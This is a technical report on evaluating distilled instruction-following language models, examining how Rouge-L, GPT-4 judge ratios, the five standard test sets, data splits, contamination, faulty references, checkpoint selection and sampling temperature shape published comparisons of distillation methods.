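# Measuring distilled instruction-following language models with Rouge-L and model judges

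## What a distilled model is and how it is usually tested

A distilled language model is a small model trained to imitate a larger one. The large model is called the teacher and the small one the student. Developers distil models because a large model needs more memory and computation for every answer it produces. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* while working on image and speech recognition, and the same terms now apply to models that write text.

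### Output probabilities and instruction tuning

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the prompt and the text so far, it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns those scores into probabilities that add up to 1. After "The capital of France is", a good model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.95 and spread the remaining 0.05 over thousands of other tokens. A program then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Before applying softmax, the program can divide the raw scores by a number called the temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and higher temperatures make them more even. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens,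 each conditional on the text before it.

A language model trained on large amounts of ordinary text learns to continue documents, so it often doesn't do what a user asks. Instruction tuning corrects much of this. Developers collect instructions, pair each with a good response, and train the model further to make that response more probable given the instruction. The most important pairs for this report come from databricks-dolly-15k (Dolly), a set of about 15,000 pairs that people wrote by hand.

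### Ways to train the student

The simplest way to train a small instruction-following model is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses no teacher. It minimises the negative log-probability that the student assigns to human-written responses. Distillation research uses this SFT baseline as a control, because a distillation method that does no better has gained nothing from the teacher.

A teacher model can help a student because its probabilities hold more information than a single right answer. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a good classifier shown a picture of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot". A student trained to match those probabilities learns which things resemble each other. In their test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was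 also trained to match the large network's softened probabilities.

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, applied the idea to machine translation in two versions. Word-level distillation keeps the existing training text but trains the student to match the teacher's whole distribution over the next token at each position, where SFT would use only the token in the text. Results tables usually label this "KD". In sequence-level distillation (SeqKD), a trained teacher generates an output for every training prompt, and the student is fine-tuned on those outputs instead of the original ones, exactly as if people had written them. The survey *KD4MT* (2026) gives "soft" and "hard" distillation as alternative names for the word-level and sequence-level versions.

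SeqKD needs only the teacher's text, so it also works when the teacher is available only through a commercial interface that doesn't return its probabilities. But one output per prompt is a very small sample of what the teacher could have written. Kim and Rush found that in German-to-English translation, the single output from the simplest search accounted for an average of 1.3% of the teacher's total probability. SeqKD still beat word-level distillation on English-to-German and roughly matched it on Thai-to-English.

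### Forward and reverse KL

Matching a distribution requires a measure of how far off the student is. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which comes in two directions. Write p(v) for the teacher's probability of token v and q(v) for the student's, and sum over the vocabulary:

Forward KL = Σ p(v) log [ p(v) / q(v) ]

Reverse KL = Σ q(v) log [ q(v) / p(v) ]

Forward KL grows large when the student gives little probability to an output that is likely under the teacher, so minimizing it pushes the student to cover everything the teacher is likely to produce. Minimizing reverse KL pushes the student to concentrate on a narrower set of likely outputs, because the penalty is large wherever the student puts probability and the teacher puts almost none.

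Both are zero when student and teacher agree exactly. The direction matters because a small student usually cannot get there and has to be wrong somewhere. Suppose the prompt asks for a primary colour and the teacher's probabilities are 0.49 for "red", 0.49 for "blue" and 0.02 for the wrong answer "purple". Suppose also that the student can end up in only one of two states (with natural logarithms):

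| Student | red | blue | purple | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Concentrated | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Forward KL is lower for the spread-out student, which answers "purple" a third of the time, while reverse KL is lower for the student that answers "red" nearly always and "blue" almost never.

Recent work on instruction following tends to favour reverse KL. Luong, Tran and Chen (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, distilled a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model into a 1-billion-parameter one. The student's average Rouge-L, which measures word overlap with reference answers, was 26.7 with reverse KL and 22.9 with forward KL. As the toy example suggests, reverse KL also had a drawback. Compared with forward KL, it made the student's wording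 more repetitive and raised its average confidence in its predictions from 0.75 to 0.91, above the teacher's. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, concluded from experiments on other tasks that the best direction seems to depend on the task.

### Training on the student's own outputs

Besides choosing a divergence, one must choose which text to compute it on. If humans or the teacher wrote the text, the student practises predicting the next token after a beginning it didn't write, but in use it has to continue its own text. One bad token can then lead it into text unlike anything in its training data, where another mistake is more likely. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, cite a worst-case result from imitation learning. If the student errs at a small rate ε on the teacher's text,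 its total error over T steps of its own text can grow like εT², so doubling the length of the answer would quadruple the error.

The remedy is on-policy distillation, in which the student generates an answer and then learns to match the teacher's probabilities at every position of that answer. Agarwal and colleagues tried it with T5 models, a family of text-to-text models from Google, and measured how much each method improved on the student they started from. The on-policy gain was 2.1 times that of the usual methods on summarisation, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on arithmetic problems. Song and Zheng point out that the teacher's probabilities may themselves be poor guidance if the student's answer has started badly.

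Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, combined student-generated text with reverse KL and called the resulting students MiniLLM. On its own, this objective favoured short or even empty answers, and small students drifted into repeating phrases to which the teacher gave high probability. The team therefore added a correction for length and mixed some of the teacher's probabilities into the sampling. Removing the length correction from a 125-million-parameter student lowered Rouge-L on Dolly's test questions from 24.6 to 14.7, even though reverse KL still went down during training.

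### The question and the standard procedure

That failure shows that a student can move closer to its teacher by the chosen measure while its answers get worse, so nobody can grade a distilled model by its training objective alone. Stylistic similarity is not sufficient either, because a student can copy a teacher's answer style closely and still lack the underlying competence, as Song and Zheng note, citing earlier work. A user of distilled models wants to know how much of the teacher's usefulness the student keeps. A researcher with a new method also wants to know whether it keeps more than existing methods do.

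Gu and colleagues, who first posted their paper in June 2023, fixed the procedure that much of the field still follows:

1. Fine-tune the teacher on Dolly. They dropped examples that were too long for the models and held back 1,000 for validation and 500 for testing, which left about 12,500 for training.
2. Distil. Train a student by each method under comparison, train the SFT baseline on the same data, and pick the version of each to test by its Rouge-L on the validation examples.
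3. Generate answers to five test sets: DollyEval (the 500 held-back examples), SelfInst, VicunaEval, S-NI and UnNI. Sample at temperature 1, five times per prompt with different random seeds.
4. Score the answers with Rouge-L against the reference answers stored in the test sets, and average over the five samples.
5. For DollyEval, SelfInst and VicunaEval, also ask GPT-4 to rate the model's answer and the reference answer from 1 to 10. Divide the model's total by the references' total and multiply by 100. This is the judge ratio, which papers often call GPT-4 feedback.

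They ran it on three model families: GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA. The LLaMA results on DollyEval, with a 13-billion-parameter teacher and 7-billion-parameter students, look like this:

| Model | Judge ratio | Rouge-L |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher (13B) | 79.0 | 29.7 |
| SFT baseline (7B) | 73.0 | 26.3 |
| Word-level distillation (7B) | 73.7 | 27.4 |
| SeqKD (7B) | 73.6 | 27.5 |
| MiniLLM (7B) | 76.4 | 29.0 |

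In the bottom row, the judge ratio of 76.4 means that GPT-4 gave the student's answers 76.4% of the points it gave the human-written references. If the references had averaged 8 out of 10, the student would have averaged about 6.1. The student's Rouge-L is 29.0, where a score of 100 requires the same words in the same order as the reference. Because a good answer can be worded in many ways, no model comes close to 100, and the teacher reaches only 29.7.

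The MiniLLM student has a judge ratio of 76.4, which is 97% of its teacher's 79.0, but the SFT baseline reaches 92% without any help from the teacher. The gap between the baseline and the teacher is therefore a better reference for judging distillation. That gap is 6.0 points of judge ratio and 3.4 points of Rouge-L. MiniLLM closes 3.4 points (57%) of the judge gap and 2.7 points (79%) of the Rouge-L gap. Word-level distillation and SeqKD each close about a tenth of the judge gap and about a third of the Rouge-L gap. MiniLLM is clearly first among the students on both measures, but the share of the teacher's advantage that a method passes on differs considerably between them.

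A student can also score higher than its teacher. On UnNI, the same MiniLLM student has a Rouge-L of 40.2 and its teacher has 38.5. Gu and colleagues conjecture that the teacher is hurt by having trained only on fixed text, and that on-policy training reduces this problem in the student. That may be right, but the procedure has no judge ratio for UnNI, so the results table has no second measure of whether the student's answers are better.

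### The procedure in 2026

The models in that table and GPT-4 are old, but researchers still use the procedure routinely. Luong and colleagues used it in April 2026, *EGAD* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) in May, and *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) in August. All three groups trained models on Dolly and reported Rouge-L on the same five test sets.

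| Paper | Teacher → student | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Luong and colleagues | Qwen3 32B → 4B; Llama 3.2 3B → 1B; OPT 6.7B → 1.3B | Claude Haiku 4.5, one answer at a time, 0 to 10 |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-2 1.5B → 760M; OPT 13B → 2.7B; "LLaMA3" 13B → 8B | GPT-4, judge ratio |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-2 1.5B → 120M; LLaMA2 7B → TinyLLaMA 1.1B; Qwen3 4B → 0.6B | GPT-5.4, pairwise comparison |

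The "LLaMA3" label is probably a mistake. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues describe distilling LLaMA-13B into LLaMA-7B, and their MiniLLM scores for the pair labeled LLaMA3, 35.5 on S-NI and 40.2 on UnNI, are identical to those Gu and colleagues reported for the original LLaMA. Zhang and colleagues also report a temperature of 0, whereas the 2023 procedure uses 1.

GPT-2, which dates from 2019, still appears in these tables for practical reasons. Li and colleagues needed about 3 GPU-hours to train their GPT-2 student, against 30 for TinyLLaMA, and using an old model pair allows researchers to compare a new method with many earlier ones. But the shared procedure makes results from different papers look more comparable than they are. For the SFT baseline of the 120-million-parameter GPT-2 on Dolly's test questions, Gu and colleagues report 23.3 Rouge-L and Li and colleagues report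 18.7. Part of the reason may be that Li and colleagues test the last version saved in training, while Gu and colleagues choose the one with the best validation score. The 4.6-point difference between these baselines is more than three times the 1.3 points by which MiniLLM beat the baseline in the original paper. A new method's score therefore means little next to a baseline from another paper, and a fair comparison requires training and scoring both students in the same set-up.

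## Choosing the test sets

Papers can disagree partly because their test items differ, since two teams can use one dataset name for different collections of prompts. Nobody designed the five standard sets for distillation. Gu and colleagues split DollyEval off from their training data and took the other four from work on instruction tuning. Peng, Li and colleagues (2023) had already used SelfInst, VicunaEval and UnNI in *Instruction Tuning with GPT-4*, where they trained Llama models on GPT-4's answers.

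| Set | Items | Source of the prompts | Source of the reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DollyEval | 500 | Databricks employees | Databricks employees |
| SelfInst | 252 | Human experts | Human experts |
| VicunaEval | 80 | GPT-4, directed by the developers of the Vicuna chatbot | ChatGPT |
| S-NI | About 9,000 before filtering by length | Human experts (instructions) | Mostly existing language-processing datasets |
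| UnNI | 10,000 before filtering by length | A language model | A language model |

### What the five sets contain

DollyEval is a random sample of Dolly. *DISTILLM* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a paper on faster distillation, describes Dolly as the work of thousands of employees of the software company Databricks. Their tasks cover brainstorming, classification, summarisation, general writing, extracting facts from a passage, and answering questions with or without a passage. One prompt asks which Dutch artist painted "Girl with a Pearl Earring", and the reference answer is the single word "Vermeer". Another supplies a paragraph about the United Kingdom and asks for its cities in alphabetical order.

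People wrote the 252 test tasks in SelfInst, with practical uses in mind. The name is misleading because it comes from Self-Instruct, a method in which a language model generates its own training instructions. In one task, the model is given an advertisement for a tyre and car repair shop and must classify the business under Restaurants, Home Services, Auto Services or Miscellaneous. The reference answer is "Auto Services".

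VicunaEval has only 80 questions, such as finding f(2) for f(x) = 5x³ − 2x + 3. Gu and colleagues use ChatGPT's answers as the references here, so Rouge-L measures how much a student's wording resembles ChatGPT's. The judge ratio also compares the student with ChatGPT, whereas on the other sets it compares the student with a person. Their 13-billion-parameter LLaMA teacher has a judge ratio of 79.0 on DollyEval, 75.5 on SelfInst and 65.1 on VicunaEval. The lower ratio on VicunaEval may reflect stronger references, harder questions or both, so an average of the three ratios is hard to interpret.

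S-NI comes from Super-Natural Instructions, a benchmark of 1,616 language-processing tasks of 76 types, each with instructions written by experts. Its test portion has about 9,000 items from 119 tasks, or roughly 75 per task. Items in the same task share an instruction but have different inputs. An item might give a product review and ask for its sentiment, with "positive" as the reference. A student that misunderstands one instruction can therefore fail dozens of items at once, so the 9,000 items provide less information than 9,000 unrelated questions would.

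A language model wrote the instructions, inputs and outputs in UnNI. *Unnatural Instructions* (2023) describes showing the model three example instructions and having it write a fourth. This produced 64,000 examples, and having the model rephrase the instructions brought the total to about 240,000. Gu and colleagues drew 10,000 items from the core set, which excludes the rephrasings. A high Rouge-L on UnNI thus means that the student's answers share words with another model's answers, which may be wrong.

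### Why papers report only the long references

Rouge-L penalises an answer for words that the reference lacks, and the penalty is much harsher when the reference is short. In its usual form, the score is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of the answer's words that match the reference in order, and the share of the reference's words that the answer matches. Take an answer that contains the whole reference, m words long, plus k other words. The two shares are m/(m + k) and 1, which gives

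Rouge-L = 100 × 2m / (2m + k)

With ten extra words, the score depends on the length of the reference like this:

| Words in the reference | Rouge-L of an answer with the whole reference and 10 extra words |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7 |
| 5 | 50.0 |
| 11 | 68.8 |
| 30 | 85.7 |

"The Dutch artist Johannes Vermeer painted Girl with a Pearl Earring" is a correct answer to the Dolly question above. It scores 16.7 because only one of its eleven words is in the reference, while the single word "Vermeer" scores 100.

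This effect is large enough that averaging Rouge-L over all reference lengths can rank a less helpful model above a more helpful one. Peng and colleagues compared three models on 9,000 items from Unnatural Instructions: GPT-4, a LLaMA model they had trained on GPT-4's answers, and Alpaca, a LLaMA model trained on answers from the older GPT-3.5. Alpaca had the highest average Rouge-L. When they grouped the items by reference length, the other two models' scores rose as the references grew and overtook Alpaca's once the length passed 4. They attribute this to GPT-4 and the model trained on its answers often wrapping a short correct answer in conversational wording. On 252 other instructions, human raters found the GPT-4-trained model more helpful in 54% of comparisons and Alpaca in 20%. On honesty and harmlessness, most comparisons were ties, with Alpaca slightly ahead.

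Gu and colleagues adopted the idea of grouping by length, but used three groups instead of Peng and colleagues' four. They divided S-NI and UnNI into items whose references have 0 to 5, 6 to 10, and 11 or more tokens. Their main results cover only the last group, as do the S-NI and UnNI columns in most papers that follow the procedure.

A separate analysis compared each distilled student with the SFT baseline in all three reference-length groups. On references of up to 5 tokens, every method scored low, with little difference between them. On longer references, MiniLLM outscored word-level distillation and SeqKD. The pattern was the same on UnNI. Gu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the short-reference results. The first is that most of the Dolly responses used in training are long sentences, so the student is trained on few answers of only a word or two. The second is that a prompt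 has few plausible short answers, so even a small student can cover most of its teacher's likely outputs, and the choice between forward and reverse KL matters less.

Both explanations are reasonable, and the conversational-wording problem alone would justify separating the groups. But short references tend to belong to items with one right answer, such as labels, names and numbers, so leaving them out removes the items where matching words comes closest to checking correctness. It also removes the group in which the new method has almost no advantage and keeps one in which it has a clear advantage. A paper that reports only the long group can claim an improvement on long answers, but it should report the short groups too if it claims an improvement at following instructions in general. For the short groups, checking whether the right label or name appears anywhere in the answer would be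 fairer than Rouge-L.

The filter applies only to S-NI and UnNI, so "Vermeer" and "Auto Services" can still count in the other sets. For the tyre shop item, one student in the comparison by Ko and colleagues just repeated the four categories: "Restaurants - Home Services - Auto Services - Miscellaneous". This doesn't answer the question, but it gets a Rouge-L of 50 because its six words include both words of the reference. A correct fifteen-word sentence that names Auto Services would get only 23.5.

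The boundaries between length groups are also somewhat ambiguous, because tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, divide the same sentence differently. An item with 10 tokens under one may have 12 under another. This matters more now that researchers distil between model families. For example, *DWA-KD* (Vu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) trains GPT-2 students from Qwen teachers, which use a different tokenizer. Anyone reusing the length groups should count words, or state which tokenizer set the boundaries and keep the same items in each group for every model.

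### Held out from what?

DollyEval is held out only in the narrow sense that the student did not train on its items. The same Databricks employees wrote those items and the training items, under the same categories, and a random draw separated the two. A student can therefore score higher on DollyEval by learning how these employees tend to phrase and format an answer. The other four sets come from different sources, so they also test whether what the student learned carries over to new kinds of prompts.

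The difference is visible in MiniLLM's Rouge-L gains over the SFT baseline, calculated from the scores that Gu and colleagues report:

| Student | DollyEval | SelfInst | VicunaEval | S-NI | UnNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 120M | 1.3 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 9.0 | 8.1 |
| GPT-2 760M | 1.0 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 7.8 | 10.6 |
| LLaMA 7B | 2.7 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 4.4 |

Gu and colleagues conclude that their method generalises well beyond its training data. The GPT-2 students' results fit that conclusion, since their gains on S-NI and UnNI are several times their gain on DollyEval. LLaMA's gains are much more even, and its gain on SelfInst is slightly smaller than its gain on DollyEval.

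I would not attribute all of the GPT-2 gains to reverse KL, though.

The team also mixed ordinary pretraining text into MiniLLM's training, and they describe no such addition for the baselines. They found that removing this text made little difference to instruction following, but they tested this on DollyEval, SelfInst and VicunaEval, not on S-NI or UnNI, where the gains are largest.

### Whether the base model has seen the test items

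A test item can also leak before distillation starts, if the base model's pretraining data contained it. The five test sets date from 2022 and 2023, after GPT-2 was released, so its pretraining data cannot have included them in their published form, although S-NI reuses older material that was already public. This is an advantage of using GPT-2 as a test subject. Qwen3 came out in 2025, when all five sets had been on the public web for about two years or more, so its pretraining data may have included them, but the dates alone cannot establish that it did.

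UnNI carries an extra risk because its makers released it as training data. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a comparison of instruction-tuning datasets, includes models trained on UnNI. A student that starts from an instruction-tuned checkpoint may already have trained on the test items, so a base checkpoint is safer.

If every student in a comparison starts from the same model, and that model was exposed to the test sets, all their scores rise. The ranking of methods is then more trustworthy than the scores, though not fully reliable, because a method that changes the base model less may preserve more memorised answers. A student that was never exposed can also pick up memorised answers from its teacher. In one of the pairs that Vu and colleagues use, the teacher is Qwen2.5 7B and the student is GPT-2 1.5B. Only the student predates the five test sets, so any memorised answers would have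 to reach it through distillation.

A tester who has the model's weights can look for memorisation directly:

1. Choose items with long references, since a model can guess a short one.
2. Give the base model the prompt and the first half of the reference, and let it continue with the most likely token at each step.
3. Count how often it reproduces the second half word for word.
4. Repeat this with newly written items of the same kind, because a capable model will complete some sentences correctly without having seen them.

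A much higher rate on the public items is good evidence of exposure. A similar rate is weaker evidence against exposure, because training on an item can help a model even if it can't reproduce the item word for word.

Some additional test sets are also less independent than they look because they reuse prompts. *How Far Can Camels Go?* evaluates models on 805 instructions, of which 252 come from SelfInst and 80 from VicunaEval. If a researcher adds this collection to the standard sets as a further check, 41% of its instructions will be repeats.

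### Different data under the same names

Ko and colleagues say that they follow the set-up of Gu and colleagues, but they divided Dolly differently:

| | Gu and colleagues | Ko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly training examples | About 12,500 | 14,000 |
| Dolly validation examples | 1,000 | 500 |
| DollyEval | 500 | 500 |

Ko and colleagues report three numbers that add up to the full 15,000, so they probably removed few or no examples with the length filter that Gu and colleagues applied.

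Both test sets have 500 items and the same name, but they are probably almost entirely different. If each team drew its items at random and independently, the expected overlap is 500 × 500 / 15,000, or about 17 items. Testing a student from one paper on the split from another is a more serious problem. Gu and colleagues trained on about 12,500 of the 15,000 Dolly examples, so a MiniLLM student would already have seen roughly 417 of the 500 test items that Ko and colleagues drew. Its score would look like a held-out result but mostly measure recall of training data. This mistake is easy to make because Gu and colleagues have released their trained models.

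The UnNI test set also varies between papers. Peng and colleagues used 9,000 items and Gu and colleagues sampled 10,000. *Unnatural Instructions* gives the size of the core set as 64,000, while Peng and colleagues give 68,000 and Ko and colleagues give 60,000. Some of that difference may come from rounding or from different releases, but it means that describing a test set as "a sample of the core set" does not identify its items.

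Both teams distilled GPT-2 1.5B into the 120-million-parameter GPT-2, so their Rouge-L scores give an idea of how much such differences matter. In each cell, the first number comes from Gu and colleagues and the second from Ko and colleagues:

| Model | DollyEval | SelfInst | VicunaEval | S-NI | UnNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 27.6 / 26.5 | 14.3 / 14.4 | 16.3 / 16.3 | 27.6 / 27.8 | 31.8 / 32.1 |
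| SFT baseline | 23.3 / 23.3 | 10.0 / 10.6 | 14.7 / 15.1 | 16.3 / 17.1 | 18.5 / 20.1 |
| MiniLLM | 24.6 / 23.8 | 13.2 / 12.4 | 16.9 / 18.3 | 25.3 / 22.6 | 26.6 / 23.3 |

The two teams' teacher scores differ by no more than 0.3 points on every set except DollyEval, the only set for which each team drew its own items. Ko and colleagues describe S-NI as 9,000 items, which is its size before filtering, but their teacher's score on it is so close to the original that it suggests they also used only the items with long references.

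MiniLLM's lead over the SFT baseline is less stable. It falls from 9.0 points in the original paper to 5.5 in the replication on S-NI, and from 8.1 to 3.2 on UnNI. The teachers' scores barely change on these sets, so different test items are an unlikely cause. Ko and colleagues ran the original MiniLLM code, but on a different number of GPUs and with a different training split. They also added ordinary pretraining text to every student's training, which removes a possible advantage MiniLLM had in the original comparison. The results don't show which of these differences reduced the lead.

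Researchers can easily fix the data problem by publishing the identifiers of their training, validation and test items, along with a list of the S-NI and UnNI items that passed the length filter. Readers could then check in minutes whether two scores come from the same test set.

### What a faulty reference does

Rouge-L scores a response by its overlap with a stored answer, and the stored answer is sometimes wrong. One SelfInst prompt asks for a bash command (an instruction typed into a Unix terminal) to "read the first 10 lines from f". The stored answer is `f.readlines(10)`, which is Python. It would also be wrong in Python, because the 10 limits the amount of text read, not the number of lines.

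Ko and colleagues noticed that the language was wrong and printed the answers of several student models. The scores below come from applying the Rouge-L formula to those answers. Punctuation is ignored, so the reference has three words: "f", "readlines" and "10".

| Student | Answer | Does it do the task? | Rouge-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISTILLM | `head -n 10 f` | Yes | 28.6 |
| MiniLLM | `cat f`, piped into `head -10` | Yes | 57.1 |
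| SFT baseline | `tail -n 10 f` | No, it reads the last 10 lines | 28.6 |
| SeqKD | `cat f` | No, it reads the whole file | 40.0 |
| Word-level distillation | `f -n 10` | No, it isn't a valid command | 66.7 |

The invalid command gets the highest score because it has "f" before "10", as the reference does. The simplest correct command ties for last with one that reads the wrong end of the file.

One such item barely changes an average. The best and worst answers here differ by 38.1 points, which adds only 0.15 points to a difference averaged over 252 items. If 13 items (about 5%) were equally bad and all favoured the same student, the effect would be 2.0 points, more than half of MiniLLM's 3.2-point gain on SelfInst with the smallest GPT-2. In practice, errors unrelated to the models will partly cancel out. Systematic errors are more worrying, such as those caused by references that share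 a style with one student's training data.

A faulty reference can also inflate the judge ratio. If GPT-4 detects the mistake, it gives the reference a low score, which lowers the references' total and raises every model's ratio. The models' ranking may stay the same, but a ratio of 80 against flawed references is a weaker result than 80 against good ones.

The share of faulty references probably differs a lot between the sets. *Unnatural Instructions* acknowledges "a fair amount of noise" in its machine-written examples. Such noise may be tolerable in training data, where a model can average over many examples, but in a test set each faulty reference lowers the scores of some good answers. One person can read all 332 items in SelfInst and VicunaEval in a day or two and count the errors. For the larger sets, checking a random sample of 100 items gives a rough estimate of the error rate. If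 5 of the 100 are wrong, the true rate is probably between 2% and 11%.

The tester should do this reading before looking at any student's answers, then remove the faulty items for every model and publish a list of them. Correcting references after seeing the answers makes it too easy to fix only those that lower a favoured method's score.

### What each set can detect

A useful test set should separate models that differ greatly in ability. Gu and colleagues report Rouge-L for two teachers of very different strength, a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and a LLaMA with 13 billion, both fine-tuned on Dolly:

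| Set | GPT-2 1.5B | LLaMA 13B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DollyEval | 27.6 | 29.7 | 2.1 |
| SelfInst | 14.3 | 23.4 | 9.1 |
| VicunaEval | 16.3 | 19.4 | 3.1 |
| S-NI (long references) | 27.6 | 35.8 | 8.2 |
| UnNI (long references) | 31.8 | 38.5 | 6.7 |

Rouge-L separates the two teachers least on DollyEval, even though their GPT-4 judge ratios there are far apart, at 58.4 and 79.0. A plausible reason is that both teachers learned the phrasing of Dolly answers, and phrasing accounts for much of the word overlap. DollyEval is good for confirming that training worked and for catching a broken student, but a small Rouge-L difference on it is weak evidence that one model is more capable than another.

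VicunaEval has a similar weakness. In Gu and colleagues' main results, the MiniLLM student has a higher Rouge-L on VicunaEval than its teacher in all seven teacher–student pairs. Even the 120-million-parameter GPT-2 scores 16.9, against 16.3 for a teacher more than ten times its size, although its judge ratio is only 34.1 and the teacher's is 48.6. It is hard to believe that the small student gives better answers. The questions are still useful for a judge or a human reader, though there are only 80 of them, but I would give almost no weight to Rouge-L here because it measures overlap with ChatGPT's wording.

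SelfInst separates the two teachers best. It has practical tasks and human-written references, and it comes from a source other than Dolly. It is also small enough for people to check, and Gu and colleagues used 50 of its prompts for their human evaluation. A tester who could keep only one of the five sets could sensibly choose SelfInst, after removing the faulty references and handling the one-word answers separately.

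S-NI covers the widest range of defined tasks, so it can show when a student has learned to chat but cannot follow an unfamiliar instruction. If only examples with long references are kept, S-NI results cannot support claims about classification or short factual answers. UnNI is an easy source of many varied prompts, but its references are another model's unverified output. If a student's score rises only on UnNI, the tester should compare a few dozen of its answers with the references before concluding that the student has improved.

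## Generating the answers to be scored

The student writes an answer to each test item, and the generation settings affect its score. The standard procedure is to sample five answers per prompt at temperature 1. Gu and colleagues also put every prompt into a fixed wrapper, limit the length to 512 tokens and use generation seeds 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Ko and colleagues use the same settings, and newer papers such as *Consistently Informative Soft-Label Temperature for Knowledge Distillation* (2026) use the same temperature and seeds.

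### The standard settings

The wrapper resembles the one used for Alpaca. It opens with "Below is an instruction that describes a task" and a request for a suitable response. Headings then mark the instruction, the input text and the place where the response should start. Every training example used this layout, so changing it at test time would make the scores partly reflect how well the student handles an unfamiliar format.

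Sampling at temperature 1 draws answers directly from the student's learned distribution. MiniLLM also has the student generate answers at this temperature during training, a step that the SFT baseline, word-level distillation and SeqKD do not include.

The 512-token limit mainly cuts off answers that fail to stop. The counts of four-word sequences published by Gu and colleagues imply that a MiniLLM answer to a DollyEval prompt averages only about 50 words. Gu and colleagues don't say whether the 512 tokens include the prompt. If the limit includes the prompt, a 300-token prompt leaves only 212 tokens for the answer. *Warmup-Distill* (2025) avoids the ambiguity by specifying 1,024 new tokens.

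Averaging the score over five seeds reduces the effect of random sampling. All five runs use the same trained student, so the spread in their scores reflects randomness in generation, not in training.

### Chat templates and reasoning passages

Developers train most newer models with a chat template, a set of special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. A tester who starts from such a model can use either its template or the Alpaca wrapper, as long as training and testing use the same one. A mismatch can also make the answer run on, sometimes into an invented next question, because the generation program stops at one end marker and the student produces another.

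Some newer models also write a long reasoning passage before the answer, which chat applications usually hide. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Thinking's outputs on reasoning problems averaged about 23,000 tokens before distillation and 43,000 after. Dolly's questions need far less reasoning, but even a short reasoning passage can use up 512 tokens before the answer begins.

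If the model's reasoning fits within the output limit, the tester has to remove it before computing Rouge-L. A final answer that exactly matches a 30-word reference scores 100 alone, but only 16.7 with 300 words of reasoning in front of it. For the five standard test sets, the simplest choice is to switch reasoning off for the teacher and every student. A tester who leaves it on needs a much higher output limit and should count an output with no final answer as a failure.

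### Choosing which checkpoint to test

Training produces a series of saved versions of the student, called checkpoints. Gu et al. test the checkpoint with the highest Rouge-L on Dolly's validation examples, and Ko et al. and Luong et al. follow them.

An alternative to Rouge-L for choosing checkpoints is validation loss, which is low when the student gives high probability to the human-written answers. Gu and colleagues prefer Rouge-L because they found, as earlier researchers had, that it agrees better with human judgement. In their LLaMA results on SelfInst, for example, the MiniLLM student has a slightly worse loss than the SFT baseline (5.33 against 5.28), yet human annotators preferred MiniLLM's answers. Ko and colleagues also saw validation loss rise during training, so choosing the lowest loss would have favoured early checkpoints.

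However, this selection tunes every method to the metric that will later score it. Ko and colleagues try up to nine combinations of learning rate and batch size for small models, train for 20 epochs (passes through the data) and validate after each one. This produces as many as 180 checkpoints per method, and they keep the one whose answers best match the wording of Dolly's. The judge then rates that same checkpoint, although another might have given more helpful answers.

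The smallest MiniLLM student has a Rouge-L of 27.4 on the validation examples and 24.6 on DollyEval. Picking the highest of many noisy validation scores inflates the score that is picked, and the validation examples may also be easier. A validation score should therefore not be reported as a result.

Methods can also receive unequal amounts of tuning. Luong and colleagues chose the main setting of DRKL, their variant of reverse KL, from eight values using Dolly's validation examples. For the competing methods, they used the values recommended in the original papers. The extra tuning probably gave DRKL only a small advantage, since its average score barely changed over a wide range of values.

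Li and colleagues test the final checkpoint, which avoids choosing a checkpoint by its Rouge-L score but makes the length of training matter more. They list 3 epochs at a learning rate of 0.00002 for GPT-2, whereas Gu and colleagues trained their small baselines for 20 epochs and tried rates from 0.00005 to 0.0005. If the SFT baseline of Li and colleagues used the listed settings, it was probably undertrained. That could explain more of the 4.6-point gap between the two papers' baselines on DollyEval than the choice of checkpoint does.

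A tester who wants comparable results can select the checkpoint with the highest validation Rouge-L and also report scores for the final checkpoint. Reporting both shows whether the ranking of methods depends on how the checkpoint was chosen.

### Why temperature 1 may favour confident students

At temperature 1, a student sometimes samples a token to which it gave a low probability, and then has to continue from that token. Gu and colleagues measured the extra error that builds up when small GPT-2 students continue their own text. This error kept growing with answer length for the baselines, but stopped growing after about 150 tokens for MiniLLM.

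A student that puts more probability on its first choice departs from it less often. In the comparison by Luong and colleagues, average confidence was 0.75 with forward KL and 0.91 with reverse KL. Distinct-2, the number of different word pairs divided by the total number of word pairs, was 0.755 with forward KL and 0.600 with reverse KL.

The following calculation is an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose two students rank the same token first at each of 20 steps. One always gives that token a probability of 0.75 and the other 0.91. The table shows the chance that each student writes the whole sequence of first choices:

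| Decoding setting | Student at 0.75 | Student at 0.91 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.003 | 0.15 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| Greedy | 1 | 1 |

(The middle row assumes that one rival token has all the remaining probability. With more rivals, both chances would be higher.)

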